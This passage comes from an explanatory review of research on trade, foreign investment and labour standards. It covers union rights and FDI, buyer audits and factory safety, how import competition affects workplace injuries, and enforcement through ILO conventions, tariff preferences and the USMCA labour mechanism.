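| Government restrictions on layoffs | Lower |
| More workers in unions | Lower |
| Centralised pay bargaining | Lower |

Cooke and Noble think the result for labour costs is positive because high pay reflects high productivity. If workers in one country cost $10 an hour and make ten shirts in that time, and workers in another cost $5 an hour and make four, the better-paid workers cost less per shirt ($1 against $1.25). Hatzius (1997), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Capital Formation and Labour Costs*, used labour costs per unit of output in Britain and Germany and found that higher costs reduced investment from abroad and increased home companies' investment in other countries. A government could also lower unit costs by holding down wages without raising productivity, so Hatzius's result supports the premise of a race more than most of the evidence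 on rights does.

*Fancy a Stay at the "Hotel California"?* (Görg, 2002) examined how the cost of leaving a country affects foreign investment. Görg compared American investment in 33 countries with their taxes on profits and an index of their hiring and firing costs. He found less investment where either was higher, especially in manufacturing, and concluded that governments can't rely on incentives to attract companies if leaving is expensive. Olney's results for OECD countries are consistent with this.

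### Why the two kinds of standard give different answers

A company can work out what a dismissal rule will cost before it invests. Suppose it is considering a factory with 500 workers, each paid $300 a month, in a country that requires six months' severance pay. Closing the factory would cost $900,000 in severance. The expected cost is $180,000 for a company that sees a one-in-five chance of leaving, but $720,000 for one that plans to move on as soon as wages rise and puts the chance at four in five. The rule therefore deters mobile companies most, which fits Olney's finding that affiliates exporting to the United States respond more than those selling locally.

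The right to form a union does not raise an employer's costs by a fixed amount. Workers may never use it. If they do, they may win higher wages, but they may also stay longer in their jobs and settle disputes without stopping work. Kucera argues that workers' rights affect investment through education, skills, and political and social stability, as well as through labour costs. These effects can offset each other, so the overall effect on investment could be close to zero even if companies dislike paying union wages.

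Rights also tend to come with other things that investors value. A government that tolerates independent unions is more likely to tolerate independent courts. Unless a study controls for this very well, it will attribute some of the courts' effect on investment to union rights.

Differences between samples can't be the whole explanation, because Cooke and Noble found the contrast within one set of countries and industries. Their results differ between the right to organise and its use. Investment was higher where governments had ratified more conventions but lower where more workers were in unions. Cooke (2001), in *Union avoidance and foreign direct investment in the USA*, similarly concludes that low union membership and decentralised bargaining helped to attract foreign companies to the United States. Union coverage in their American subsidiaries fell steeply over two decades.

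Companies may therefore accept a country where workers can legally organise, provided that few do. If so, a government wanting to please them would gain little by repealing union rights and more by letting employers discourage unions in practice. This would fit Davies and Vadlamannati's argument about enforcement. But it is hard to reconcile with Kucera's results, because he counted violations in practice and still found no clear benefit for countries with more of them.

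### The answer depends on the sector

Im and McLaren report that a 2012 study by the political scientists Robert and Shannon Blanton found that stronger rights reduced total FDI but increased FDI in manufacturing. The Blantons' 2007 study had found a positive effect overall. Im and McLaren also cite a study by Elizabeth Asiedu and Donald Lien, which found that democracy increases FDI in countries where natural resources are a small share of exports and reduces it where they dominate.

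One plausible reason is that a mining company has to go where the ore is and needs relatively few workers, so it gains little from a skilled and settled workforce and may prefer a government that can suppress strikes. A manufacturer can choose among many countries and may care more about skills and turnover. This result fits poorly with the usual account of a race to the bottom, in which governments compete hardest for factories. However, manufacturing includes cars and chemicals as well as clothing, and a positive average could hide a preference for weak rights among companies that need only cheap labour for sewing.

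The mix of sectors receiving FDI also changes over time. In Latin America, manufacturing's share fell from about 65 per cent in 1988 to 37.5 per cent in 1999, according to figures that Daude and colleagues cite. The share going to services rose from 25 to about 55 per cent as governments privatised and deregulated. A company that buys a telephone network can't move it to a country with weaker unions, so a study of total FDI in the late 1990s would largely cover investors who weren't choosing a place to produce for export.

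Most of this research concerns American investors in the 1980s and 1990s, who faced scrutiny from activists and reporters at home. Investors from countries without such scrutiny might behave differently. *When Repressed Civil Society Attracts Foreign Investors* (Sae-Phoo, Li and Cahyafitri) examines this possibility for Chinese investment in Southeast Asia.

### Exports and working hours

Buyers who order from a foreign supplier have less at stake than companies that build a factory, so they could respond more quickly to a difference in cost. To look for this response, Rodrik measured the share of textiles and clothing in each country's exports, excluding fuels. After he allowed for schooling and the size of the workforce relative to land, most labour standards made no significant difference, but countries with a longer legal working week exported relatively more textiles and clothing. This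 resembles the findings on dismissal, because longer hours also lower an employer's costs directly. When he separated countries above and below $6,000 of income per person, child labour also mattered in some versions of the analysis.

Another study, by Jai Mah in 1997, found that developing countries exported less relative to GDP if they had ratified conventions on union rights and discrimination. Its only control was the interest rate, so it can't separate the effect of the conventions from that of other differences between countries.

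### Orders for individual factories

National trade figures can't show whether a buyer prefers one factory to another. *Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2018) uses the records of a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for retailers and brands. Retailers made about 79 per cent of the purchases, and importers based in North America made 73 per cent. The main analysis covers 2,447 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012.

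The agent had its own code of conduct on labour and environmental standards. Auditors spent one or two days in each factory, assessed it in 13 areas such as wages and working hours, and gave it a grade from A to D. Distelhorst and Locke treat A and B as compliant. Audits miss many violations, especially of the right to organise, but prospective buyers saw these results, so the results are a fair measure of what buyers knew.

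In 2012 compliant factories received orders worth $4.1 million on average, and non-compliant factories $2.5 million. Compliant factories were also larger, delivered on time more often and had fewer quality problems, which explains much of the gap. Distelhorst and Locke therefore compared each factory with itself in other years, while allowing for changes that affected all factories. They estimated that when a factory moved from failing to passing, its annual orders rose by about $110,000, or 4 per cent of average orders, with a margin of error from 1 to 7 per cent.

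The 4 per cent figure probably understates the gain. The regression uses the logarithm of orders, and its coefficient of 0.143 implies that a factory's orders rise by about 15 per cent when it passes. The 4 per cent seems to come from dividing the dollar gain at a mid-sized factory, with orders of roughly $700,000, by average orders of about $2.6 million, which a few very large factories pull up.

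The table converts the coefficients for each industry into percentages in the same way.

| Industry | Change in orders when a factory becomes compliant | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | +21% | +7% to +36% |
| Furniture and home decor | −1% | −20% to +22% |
| Toys | +7% | −13% to +31% |
| Cookware | +3% | −17% to +29% |
| Other products | +6% | −40% to +89% |

Only the estimate for clothing is statistically significant. Distelhorst and Locke attribute this to three decades of campaigns against sweatshops, which made clothing brands afraid of being linked to abuses. The explanation is reasonable, but the margins of error for the other industries are so wide that the effect in any of them could be as large as the one for clothing.

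Part of the gain may also come from orders affecting conditions. For example, a buyer that plans to order more from a factory may first insist that it pass an audit. Distelhorst and Locke reduce this problem by matching factories with similar earlier trends in orders. They still find that factories gain orders when they start to comply and lose a smaller amount when they stop. When they instead control for each factory's own trend, the estimate stays positive but is no longer statistically significant.

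The agent's records also leave out the factories' sales to other customers. If a factory raised its prices to pay for better conditions, some of those customers may have left while the agent's reputation-conscious clients ordered more. The records would then show a reward for compliance even if the factory's total sales had not changed.

Chikako Oka's 2012 study of Cambodian factories, which Distelhorst and Locke cite, also suggests that buyers with a reputation to protect reward compliant factories with longer relationships. Those factories were in an ILO monitoring programme that few other countries had.

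The retailers may have given factory owners some reason to improve conditions, but they gave governments little reason to improve union rights. About 78 per cent of the agent's purchases, by value, came from countries in the bottom quarter of the world for freedom of association. A factory in a country that banned independent unions could still pass an audit by paying the minimum wage and keeping its fire exits clear.

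Even factory owners faced limited pressure, since only about a fifth of factories passed in 2012. In Bangladesh, roughly 19 in 20 of the agent's suppliers failed, and retailers bought from them anyway. The data end a few months before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, so they describe how buyers behaved when auditors knew about the risks in Bangladeshi factories but most shoppers did not yet.

### What compliance costs

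Whether the extra orders make compliance worthwhile depends on what compliance costs. Direct measurements are rare. Distelhorst and Locke cite a 2014 estimate by the Fair Wear Foundation, which works with clothing brands on factory conditions. The Foundation calculated that garment makers in China and Vietnam would have to raise sewing wages by 10 to 102 per cent to pay a living wage, which would raise the price importers pay for each garment by 2 to 12 per cent. The percentage increase in price is much smaller because fabric, overheads and other costs make up most of the price.

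A living wage is usually well above the legal minimum, so a factory that only has to meet the law might pay less than this. But the estimate leaves out shorter hours, safer buildings and pollution controls.

Suppose a factory has $1 million in orders and a profit margin of 2 per cent, so it earns $20,000. If its customers respond to better standards by paying 4 per cent more for the same goods, it earns an extra $40,000. If they instead buy 4 per cent more goods at the old price, its profit rises by $800, and even a 15 per cent rise in volume would add only $3,000. Paying a living wage would cost the factory between $20,000 and $120,000. Higher prices could cover the lower end of that range, but higher volumes would cover very little of the cost.

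The agent supplied only the total value of orders, so the data don't show how much of the gain came from higher prices. Distelhorst and Locke can conclude only that, for these factories and buyers, it can't be true both that compliance makes a factory less competitive and that buyers won't pay for it.

Rodrik estimated a much larger cost at the national level. In data for 1985 to 1988, manufacturing labour costs were $4,849 to $8,710 higher per worker in countries with better child labour laws or enforcement, after allowing for income per person. He didn't believe child labour laws alone could cost so much, and thought they reflected labour standards in general. They may also reflect differences in productivity that income per person doesn't capture.

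### What officials believe

Sarosh Kuruvilla's 1996 study of Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and India, discussed in *International Trade and Core Labour Standards*, found that governments restricted labour rights in the early stages of promoting exports because they thought foreign investors required predictable labour conditions. Kuruvilla offers no evidence on whether the restrictions were necessary. Exports and foreign investment were growing quickly at the time, so officials could easily have concluded that the restrictions were working.

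Fear of losing investment can also stop governments from raising standards, an effect known as regulatory chill. An article in The American Prospect that argues for worldwide labour standards claims that Mexico resisted a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement partly because higher labour costs could send investment and jobs to Guatemala, the Caribbean and Asia.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind can last because acting on them doesn't reveal the error. In the earlier example of two governments competing for shirt factories, each does better by protecting unions if factories rarely move. But if officials in both countries wrongly believe that factories move easily, both governments repress unions, and each gets the poor result its officials expected. To discover the mistake, one government would have to protect unions while the other was still repressing them, which both are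 afraid to do.

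## What trade does to conditions inside workplaces

Employers can change much about working conditions without any change in the law, for example by adding fire exits or speeding up production lines. Country scores for union rights don't capture such changes, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and injury records within individual countries.

### Factories that export

An Indonesian labour-force survey asked workers whether conditions such as safety and medical benefits had improved since the previous year. A 2009 study by Robertson and colleagues, summarised by Im and McLaren, found that workers in better-paid industries were more likely to say yes. Workers in textiles and clothing, which had expanded sharply because of foreign direct investment, earned much more and reported improvements more often than workers in agriculture, which had shrunk. This fits the idea that foreign investment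 improves pay and conditions together, but clothing factories and farms differ in many other ways.

Comparing exporters with other factories in the same industry would not show whether exporting improves safety, because good managers may both run safer factories and win more foreign customers. Suppose 80 per cent of well-run factories have working fire alarms, compared with 20 per cent of badly run ones. If only the well-run factories export, exporters will look much safer even if exporting has no effect on safety.

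Tanaka (2020), in *Exporting Sweatshops?*, addressed this selection problem in Myanmar, which opened rapidly to foreign trade after 2011 as other governments lifted sanctions. She surveyed garment and food-processing firms between 2013 and 2015. To isolate the effect of exporting, she used differences in firms' access to foreign markets that came from what they made or how close they were to an airport.

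Tanaka found that exporting improved fire safety, health management and workers' freedom to negotiate. It also made firms larger and better managed, and made labour audits more likely. Wages rose and hours fell, but neither effect was statistically significant. In earlier drafts, she had described the wage effect as large in 2016 and weakly positive in 2017.

Tanaka suggests that pressure from foreign buyers may explain the gains. Auditors can check a fire exit more easily than actual working hours, so buyers' pressure would probably improve fire safety first. Her method assumes that being near an airport affects conditions only through exports, but firms near a city's airport might compete harder for workers, and so treat them better, without exporting anything.

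American plants also became safer when they exported more. Li and Liang (2022), in *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, compared each plant with itself over time and used other countries' tariff cuts to identify increases in foreign demand. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate by 0.7 per cent. Plants with low injury rates improved more, so exports widened the gap between safe and dangerous workplaces.

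In Denmark, by contrast, a 2016 study by Hummels, Munch and Xiang that combined data on workers' health with data on their employers found that when exports rose, workers put in more effort and earned more, but faced a higher risk of injury and illness. New orders could plausibly make work safer or more dangerous, since they give managers both more money to spend on safety and more reason to hurry people. Which effect is larger may depend on whether a factory hires more workers or pushes its existing staff harder.

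Exports can also make jobs less secure. In *Trade Liberalization and Working Conditions* (2022, updated 2025), Alvarez, Orefice and Toubal studied how the European Union's enlargement affected workers in Eastern Europe. Workers in regions whose exporters gained most from tariff cuts became more likely to have temporary contracts and to work non-standard hours, especially if they were production workers. According to a seminar abstract from DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, the data cover 4.3 million workers. Those in the regions that gained most were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a temporary contract than those in the regions that gained least, and the effect lasted more than a decade.

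Alvarez and colleagues found no significant effect of exports on wages. They suggest that firms could expand without raising pay because enough unemployed people wanted jobs. Their results are compatible with Tanaka's, because a factory can improve its fire safety while hiring more people on short contracts. Comparing regions avoids the problem that better firms choose to export, although regions may differ in ways that tariffs don't capture.

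### Pressure from activists and buyers

Better conditions in exporting factories could come from customers' demands rather than from exporting itself. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against Nike, Adidas and Reebok over conditions at their Indonesian suppliers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, cites a 2010 study by the economists Harrison and Scorse, which found that the campaigns led Indonesia's government to raise minimum wages. Real wages rose considerably, at some cost to firms but with no significant effect on employment. In a race to the bottom, the government would have held wages down.

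Boudreau also cites a 2019 study by Amengual and Distelhorst of suppliers to the American clothing company Gap. It compared factories that scored just below an audit cut-off with factories just above it, which should otherwise have been almost identical. A failing grade improved later compliance only if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

Boudreau's own study is the strongest test of buyers' pressure because she randomised which factories received it. After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh's government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, which they had not done voluntarily. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing buyers that included Walmart and Target, agreed to enforce the requirement on its suppliers. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau randomly chose half of 84 supplier factories, employing nearly 92,000 people in total, to go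 through the Alliance's programme first. It consisted of a little training for committee members and six months of close monitoring through reports, phone calls and visits.

After three to four months, the chosen factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on an index of compliance with the committee law. Their committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of physical safety and awareness improved by 0.16 standard deviations, which would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

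The injury figures were harder to interpret. In the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers who visited the factory's clinic fell by 15 to 16 per cent. But the official injury registers recorded slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones. Boudreau expected this kind of increase, because a stronger committee makes workers more willing to report injuries and may record accidents more carefully. From the registers alone, she might have concluded that the programme made factories more dangerous. Country scores that count reported violations of union rights could mislead in a similar way.

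The committees did not lead factories to cut wages or jobs, and labour productivity probably fell by no more than about 3 per cent, if it fell at all. Five months later, the factories in the programme still followed the committee law better and had higher safety scores, but the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. The study was too small to measure any effect on deaths or severe injuries, the dangers that had led to the law.

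Almost all the gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. So if exporters are better managed to begin with, pressure from buyers may work well on them but achieve little in factories that currently sell only at home.

Boudreau's experiment also can't show what happens outside the factories, but Costa Rica provides some evidence. Multinationals there introduced "responsible sourcing" policies, which set minimum standards for their suppliers, such as wage floors, limits on hours and safety rules. According to VoxEU's *Responsible sourcing*, companies write these standards into contracts and check them through outside audits.

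*Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Urena, Faber and colleagues, 2022) found that suppliers subject to responsible sourcing policies raised the pay of workers who had earned low wages, but they also lost sales, cut jobs and employed a smaller share of low-wage workers. Im and McLaren add that an earlier version of the study found no improvement in productivity.

Alfaro-Urena and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects on everyone else. About a third of low-wage workers had jobs at the affected suppliers, and they gained significantly. Most low-wage workers lost, because the policies indirectly lowered their wages and raised prices. The estimates for the suppliers come directly from data, while the losses elsewhere depend on the model's assumptions. Still, a study that only compared suppliers' wages with other firms' would have missed those losses.

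Cost may explain the difference between Costa Rica and Bangladesh. A committee takes a few hours of people's time, whereas a wage floor raises the cost of every hour a low-paid employee works.

### American plants and Chinese imports

A factory that competes with imports may have to cut costs quickly. *The effects of import competition on worker health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016) examines whether American manufacturers cut costs at the expense of safety as Chinese imports grew between 1996 and 2007.

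They argue that a plant in danger of closing has less reason to prevent injuries. An injury costs an employer money for years through higher insurance premiums, lost productivity and bad publicity, but these costs end if the employer goes out of business. For example, if an injury costs $2,000 a year for five years, a plant with a 5 per cent chance of closing each year can expect to pay about $8,600, but one with a 30 per cent chance only about $3,900. Managers at the second plant therefore have more reason to spend their time raising output rather than improving safety.

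McManus and Schaur tested this using records that about 50,000 plants a year submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. They compared each plant with itself over time. Because American demand could affect both imports and injuries, they predicted Chinese imports into the United States from Chinese imports into eight other rich countries.

McManus and Schaur also used a change in American trade policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. It then made the low rates permanent, which removed the risk of a sudden rise. The change mattered most in industries where tariffs would have risen furthest. The table shows the results from their 2014 working paper, as percentage points added to the growth in a plant's injury rate over five years.

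| Source of competition | Smallest tenth of plants | Median plant | Largest tenth of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in Chinese imports | +13 | +10 | Not significant |
| Permanently low tariffs | +5.8 | Small rise, not significant | Small fall, not significant |

Import growth added about one injury a year for every 100 workers in the smallest plants. Other research suggests that workers value avoiding an injury at between 75 and 200 per cent of a year's pay, so this extra risk is equivalent to a pay cut of about 1 to 2 per cent.

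McManus and Schaur estimate that Chinese imports caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7 per cent of all cases in manufacturing. Li and Liang estimate that exports prevented about 55,000 a year. The studies use different methods, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the net effect. But trade apparently had large effects on American workers' safety in both directions.

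The timing fits their theory less well. A plant that expects to close should neglect safety soon after the competition begins, but the effects were small and not statistically significant after two or three years, and larger after four or five. Their longer comparisons also include only plants that survived throughout, so the rise in injury rates was not, on the whole, at plants that closed. One explanation is that the competition built up slowly. Another, which McManus and Schaur mention, is that workers who fear losing their jobs work harder and accept more danger, which could happen even at a plant that isn't about to close.

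Later studies also find that import competition makes workplaces more dangerous. The Translational Research Center's *Import penetration and workplace safety* (2025) summarises research by Mao and colleagues on American manufacturers between 2002 and 2011. Chinese imports raised injuries and reduced spending on safety, which supports the idea that firms save money by taking risks with workers' health. The effect was weaker for firms whose products were harder to replace with Chinese ones. *Trade exposure, immigrants and workplace injuries*, by Filomena, Picchio and Lo Turco, finds that safety in Italian manufacturing worsened between 2008 and 2019 in areas where competition from Chinese imports increased.

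The damage extends beyond injuries. *The effects of import competition on health in the local economy* (Lang, McManus and Schaur, 2019) compared American regions with more and less exposure to Chinese imports and found that employed workers in more exposed regions had worse health, especially mental health. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added about three days of poor mental health a year for the average adult.

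*The China Syndrome* (2013) found that Chinese imports also reduced wages and raised unemployment in exposed local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. But McManus and Schaur note that the same research found no significant effect on manufacturing wages. Looking only at factory workers' pay would therefore miss most of the harm to those who kept their jobs.

The losses can also spread to people who never worked in a factory. In *Firm Trade Exposure, Labor Market Competition, and the Worker Incidence of Trade*, Carballo and Mansfield (2025) found that workers at highly exposed multinational manufacturers lost the most earnings. But entry-level service workers and job-seekers bore a large share of the total losses, because people who lost factory jobs or could not get them competed for work elsewhere. Comparing exposed plants with unexposed ones would understate the harm if conditions at the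 unexposed plants also deteriorated.

### Safer industries, more dangerous plants

Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, seem to contradict all this. They used official industry-level injury statistics from 1992 to 2011 and predicted Chinese imports much as McManus and Schaur did. Industries that faced more competition from China had lower injury rates. A rise in imports from the level of a lightly exposed industry to that of a heavily exposed one was associated with about one fewer injury a year per 100 workers, or 12 per cent of the average rate.

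Both findings can be true because imports eliminated dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. The table gives an invented example of an industry with two plants.

| | Workers before | Injuries per 100 workers before | Workers after | Injuries per 100 workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plant | 1,000 | 12 | 500 | 13 |
| Safe plant | 1,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Whole industry | 2,000 | 8 | 1,500 | 7 |

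The industry's injury rate falls from 8 to 7, although nobody who still has a job is safer and 500 people are in more danger. Lai and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Industries with more Chinese competition had a larger share of safe jobs, which involve less manual work. Across American manufacturing, injuries fell by about 80 per cent between 1991 and 2011, while jobs fell by only 30 to 40 per cent.

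Lai and colleagues urge caution about their own result. When they controlled for union membership and safety inspections, the link with serious injuries was no longer statistically significant in their year-by-year estimates, though it remained strong when they compared 1991 with 2011. They also found no effect in a test based on the 2001 tariff change, but that test is unreliable because injury rates in the industries they compared were already moving differently before 2001. McManus and Schaur's version of the test is less vulnerable to this problem because it allows each industry its own long-run trend, but their results from import growth are probably the safer guide.

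Industry averages are therefore a poor measure of whether trade makes a given job more dangerous. National averages, such as those behind the country scores, are even worse because they combine exporting plants that may be improving with plants that are losing to imports.

### Worse conditions under the same law

Governments sometimes relax safety rules to attract business. Im and McLaren cite India, which began cutting regulation in 2014 to improve its World Bank "Ease of Doing Business" ranking and attract more FDI. About 6,500 people died at work there between 2015 and 2020, and some commentators blamed the policy. Judging whether they were right would require comparing that number with deaths in earlier years and in similar countries that kept their rules.

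The American evidence is different because it doesn't depend on any change in the rules. McManus and Schaur find that injuries rose more in some plants than in others, even though the same federal safety law covered them all. Lai and colleagues note that the government could have caused this by inspecting struggling firms less strictly, but say they don't know whether this happened.

A more recent study makes it less likely that inspectors went easy on firms under pressure from imports. *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (2025) found that firms facing intense competition broke more safety rules and paid higher penalties, and that cuts in import tariffs made the violations worse. Lenient inspection would probably have reduced recorded violations and penalties.

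These findings concern employers responding to competition, which isn't a race to the bottom in the sense of governments undercutting each other. The distinction matters for policy because a treaty that stopped governments from lowering their standards would do little for a worker whose employer has cut back on safety. More inspections might help, and so might stronger unions, since the 2025 study found that unions reduced the effect of competition on safety.

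But competition can also weaken unions. Lai and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 which found that union membership fell in American industries that faced more imports. Workers in those industries could therefore lose some of their protection when they need it most, even if no government changes the law.

Most of the research on plants that lose out to imports covers the United States and Italy. Chan and Ross were worried about poor countries competing with each other for the same orders, but the studies of Myanmar and Bangladesh cover factories that were winning foreign orders. A Mexican clothing factory that lost its American customers to China in 2002 may well have cut corners as the small American plants did, probably with fewer inspectors to notice.

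## Whether the findings depend on rules that restrain competition

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom among exporters, but many of the countries they studied already faced international labour rules. Competitive pressure on governments may be weak, or it may be strong but restrained by these rules. If the rules are restraining it, weakening them could start a race.

In the earlier example of two governments competing for shirt factories, each gained one point by repressing unions, whatever the other did. Suppose importing countries now punish repression, with an expected penalty of 1.5 points. A government that represses alone gets 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets when both protect unions. If its rival represses, it gets 0.5 by also repressing and 1 by protecting unions. Both governments therefore protect unions, and a researcher would find no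 race, just as if factories never moved. With an expected penalty of half a point, both would still repress unions. The rules can therefore explain the absence of a race only if the expected penalty for breaking them exceeded the gain from repression.

### ILO conventions

Menashe notes in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced* that the ILO has so little power of its own that in practice it relies on outsiders, including national bodies and multinational companies, to enforce its conventions.

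Conventions could still restrain a race if competitors ratified them together and then complied. In *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014) studied ratifications of the core conventions from 1948 to 2009. They expected governments to use the ILO to secure the standards they wanted at home while reducing the risk of a competitive disadvantage. A government that wanted to legalise strikes, for instance, would be more willing to sign if rival exporters had signed. The paper describes ratification as interdependent, meaning that one government's decision depends on what others have done. This suggests that officials worry about competitors, although governments may also ratify because it has become normal among their neighbours.

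Compliance is the main weakness of these rules. Davies and Vadlamannati found that ratification is associated with better laws but worse practices. Peksen and Blanton (2017), in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, examined seven core conventions over the period 1981 to 2011 and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. They suggest that the conventions might weaken the rights they recognise. One possible reason is that a government can answer its critics by pointing to its ratification, and so has less need to change anything.

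But the correlation doesn't prove that ratification does harm. Governments with bad records may ratify because they are under pressure to improve. ILO experts also regularly review how countries apply the conventions they have ratified, and Mosley and Uno's coders read those reviews. A country could therefore have more violations on record after ratifying without committing more.

Either way, the conventions do not explain Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's result well, because it concerns practices rather than laws. At most, they help to explain why governments seldom follow each other in weakening union law.

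### Tariff preferences

A government that breaks a trade condition can lose money. In the years the cross-country studies cover, the most important condition was probably the one that the United States added in 1984 to the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), its programme of lower tariffs for poorer countries. Those countries had to be "taking steps" to protect workers' rights, but Congress did not define what that meant.

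Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci (2018), in *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home*, tested whether the United States applied this condition sincerely or used it as an excuse to keep out competing goods. They covered 150 countries from 1986 to 2012 and measured workers' rights on a three-point scale. Almost all cases begin with a petition from outside the government. Since 1984, 180 labour-rights petitions have been filed against 56 countries, and the American labour federation AFL-CIO and the International Labor Rights Forum were involved in more than three quarters of them. The government accepts roughly half of all petitions for review.

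The United States can also withdraw the lower tariff from a single product, such as canned pineapple from the Philippines, usually because the country already exports a lot of it. The table shows which factors are associated with each kind of penalty. The first two columns cover whole countries, and the third covers single products from 2002 to 2009.

| Feature of the country | Under review | Suspended | Value of products excluded |
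|---|---|---|---|
| Worse workers' rights | More likely | More likely | No clear link |
| More exports that threaten weak American industries | More likely | No clear link | Higher |
| Foreign policy further from that of the United States | No clear link | More likely | No clear link |

A country whose record on workers' rights was one standard deviation worse than average was about twice as likely to be under review, and more than four times as likely to be suspended, as one whose record was one standard deviation better than average. The United States was no more likely to act on a bad record when the country was also a strong competitor. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that the United States applied the condition somewhat sincerely to countries but ignored workers' rights when it excluded products.

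The penalties for bad labour records were small, however. Between 2002 and 2009, rights-based suspensions removed about $216 million of goods a year from a programme worth $25 billion. Product exclusions removed about $6.5 billion, thirty times as much. About 5 per cent of beneficiaries were under review at any time and less than 1 per cent were fully suspended.

The threat of suspension clearly didn't always work. Of the 106 beneficiaries with a score in 2011, 35 had severe violations and 66 had moderate ones. Rare suspensions alone don't prove that the threat was weak, because the United States would never need to carry out a threat that always worked.

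The programme also excluded many clothing, textile and footwear products from the start. A government that repressed unions in its shirt factories therefore had no lower tariff on shirts to lose, but it could lose the lower tariffs on its other exports, because the condition applies to violations in any industry. A suspension can also lead to cuts in American aid, military assistance and investment guarantees.

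### Do the cases improve conditions?

Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain when the United States acts, but not whether its action helps workers. Lyall's *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) matched 53 GSP labour cases to changes in each country's labour conditions. About half the cases coincided with improvements in independent union participation, freedom from forced labour and equality in employment.

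Conditions might have improved anyway, especially if petitioners tend to file when they are at their worst. Lyall therefore used generalised synthetic control, which uses the paths of countries that faced no case to estimate what would have happened without one. The results suggest that the cases may have caused the improvements.

Lyall found that the best predictor of a case's success was whether the country was a political ally of the United States, as measured by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly. Many scholars had assumed that pressure works best on countries that depend heavily on the trade benefits at stake. Lyall infers that the cases work more through reputation and strategic calculation than through outright coercion.

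The United States is more likely to suspend tariff benefits for countries whose foreign policy differs from its own, but its cases succeed more often against allies. If allies improve because they value the relationship, the rule restrains them even though they are unlikely to lose their benefits. But cases against allies may also succeed for other reasons. For example, allies may be more democratic, with unions that can use American pressure to win reforms they were already close to winning.

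European evidence is thinner. In a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Beiter studied GSP+, a European Union scheme that gives extra tariff cuts to poorer countries that ratify and apply a list of conventions. Beiter compared 16 countries inside and outside the scheme, using ILO reports from 2014 to 2016. The three worst violators were all beneficiaries. A comparison this small can't show what those countries would have done without the scheme, but it doesn't support the idea that the scheme held standards up.

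### Labour clauses in trade agreements

The United States first attached labour provisions to a free trade agreement in 1994, in a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor Enforcement Issues in U.S. FTAs* (2023), disputes about freedom of association and the right to organise could go no further than consultations between ministers. A later agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic had one enforceable labour provision, which required governments to enforce their own labour laws.

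These details may explain why Dewan and Ronconi found that labour inspection increased in Latin American countries that signed trade agreements with the United States, but not in Mexico, whose side agreement had few penalties.

The case that rules restrain competitive pressure is stronger here. Ronconi's earlier work found that Latin American governments inspected less as they opened up to trade, whereas the trade agreements seem to have increased inspections. Still, governments that were about to sign may already have been planning to hire inspectors, and American money for enforcement may have mattered more than any fear of losing trade.

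### Complaints against a single factory

The United States, Mexico and Canada replaced NAFTA with the USMCA in July 2020. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism lets the United States act against individual factories in Mexico that deny workers the right to organise or bargain.

A 2026 case shows the steps. The Japanese company Yokohama Rubber was expanding in Mexico after closing a tyre plant in Virginia. In August, a Mexican union and a network of lawyers complained of retaliation against supporters of an independent union at the company's plant in Coahuila. According to STL.News' *U.S. Targets Yokohama Tire Plant in Mexico* (2026), an American committee found enough evidence to proceed, and on 25 September the United States asked Mexico to investigate. Mexico had 10 days to decide whether to do so and 45 days from the request to finish. Meanwhile, the United States suspended the final settlement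 of import duties ("liquidation") on goods from the plant. The goods can still enter the country, but the importer can't be sure what it will owe.

In practice, a remedy can take much longer. In October 2025, a union complained about a Yazaki car-parts plant in Guanajuato. *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), announced the end of the case in August 2026. Yazaki had promised to stay neutral between unions and to respect minority unions, and the Mexican government had trained the staff on their rights.

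The mechanism is being used more often. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) reports that USTR counted 51 cases between July 2020 and late October 2026, 14 of them in 2026. In December 2024, USTR reported that 22 cases had led to a remediation plan or a settlement. Workers had received back pay in 15 cases and got their jobs back in 12, and 11 cases had ended with an independent union representing the workforce. Few disputes go to an international panel. When the United States won a panel case over the Camino Rojo gold mine, the U.S. Department of Labor described it as only the second successful labour case under the dispute rules of any trade agreement.

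The penalty is better targeted than a GSP suspension because it falls on the employer that broke the rules. However, Mexico had about 3,200 export assembly plants in 2002, and even if it has no more today, 51 cases in six years is a small number. The published outcomes also have no comparison group. Workers who can file a complaint may already be well organised, and some might have won their union without filing one.

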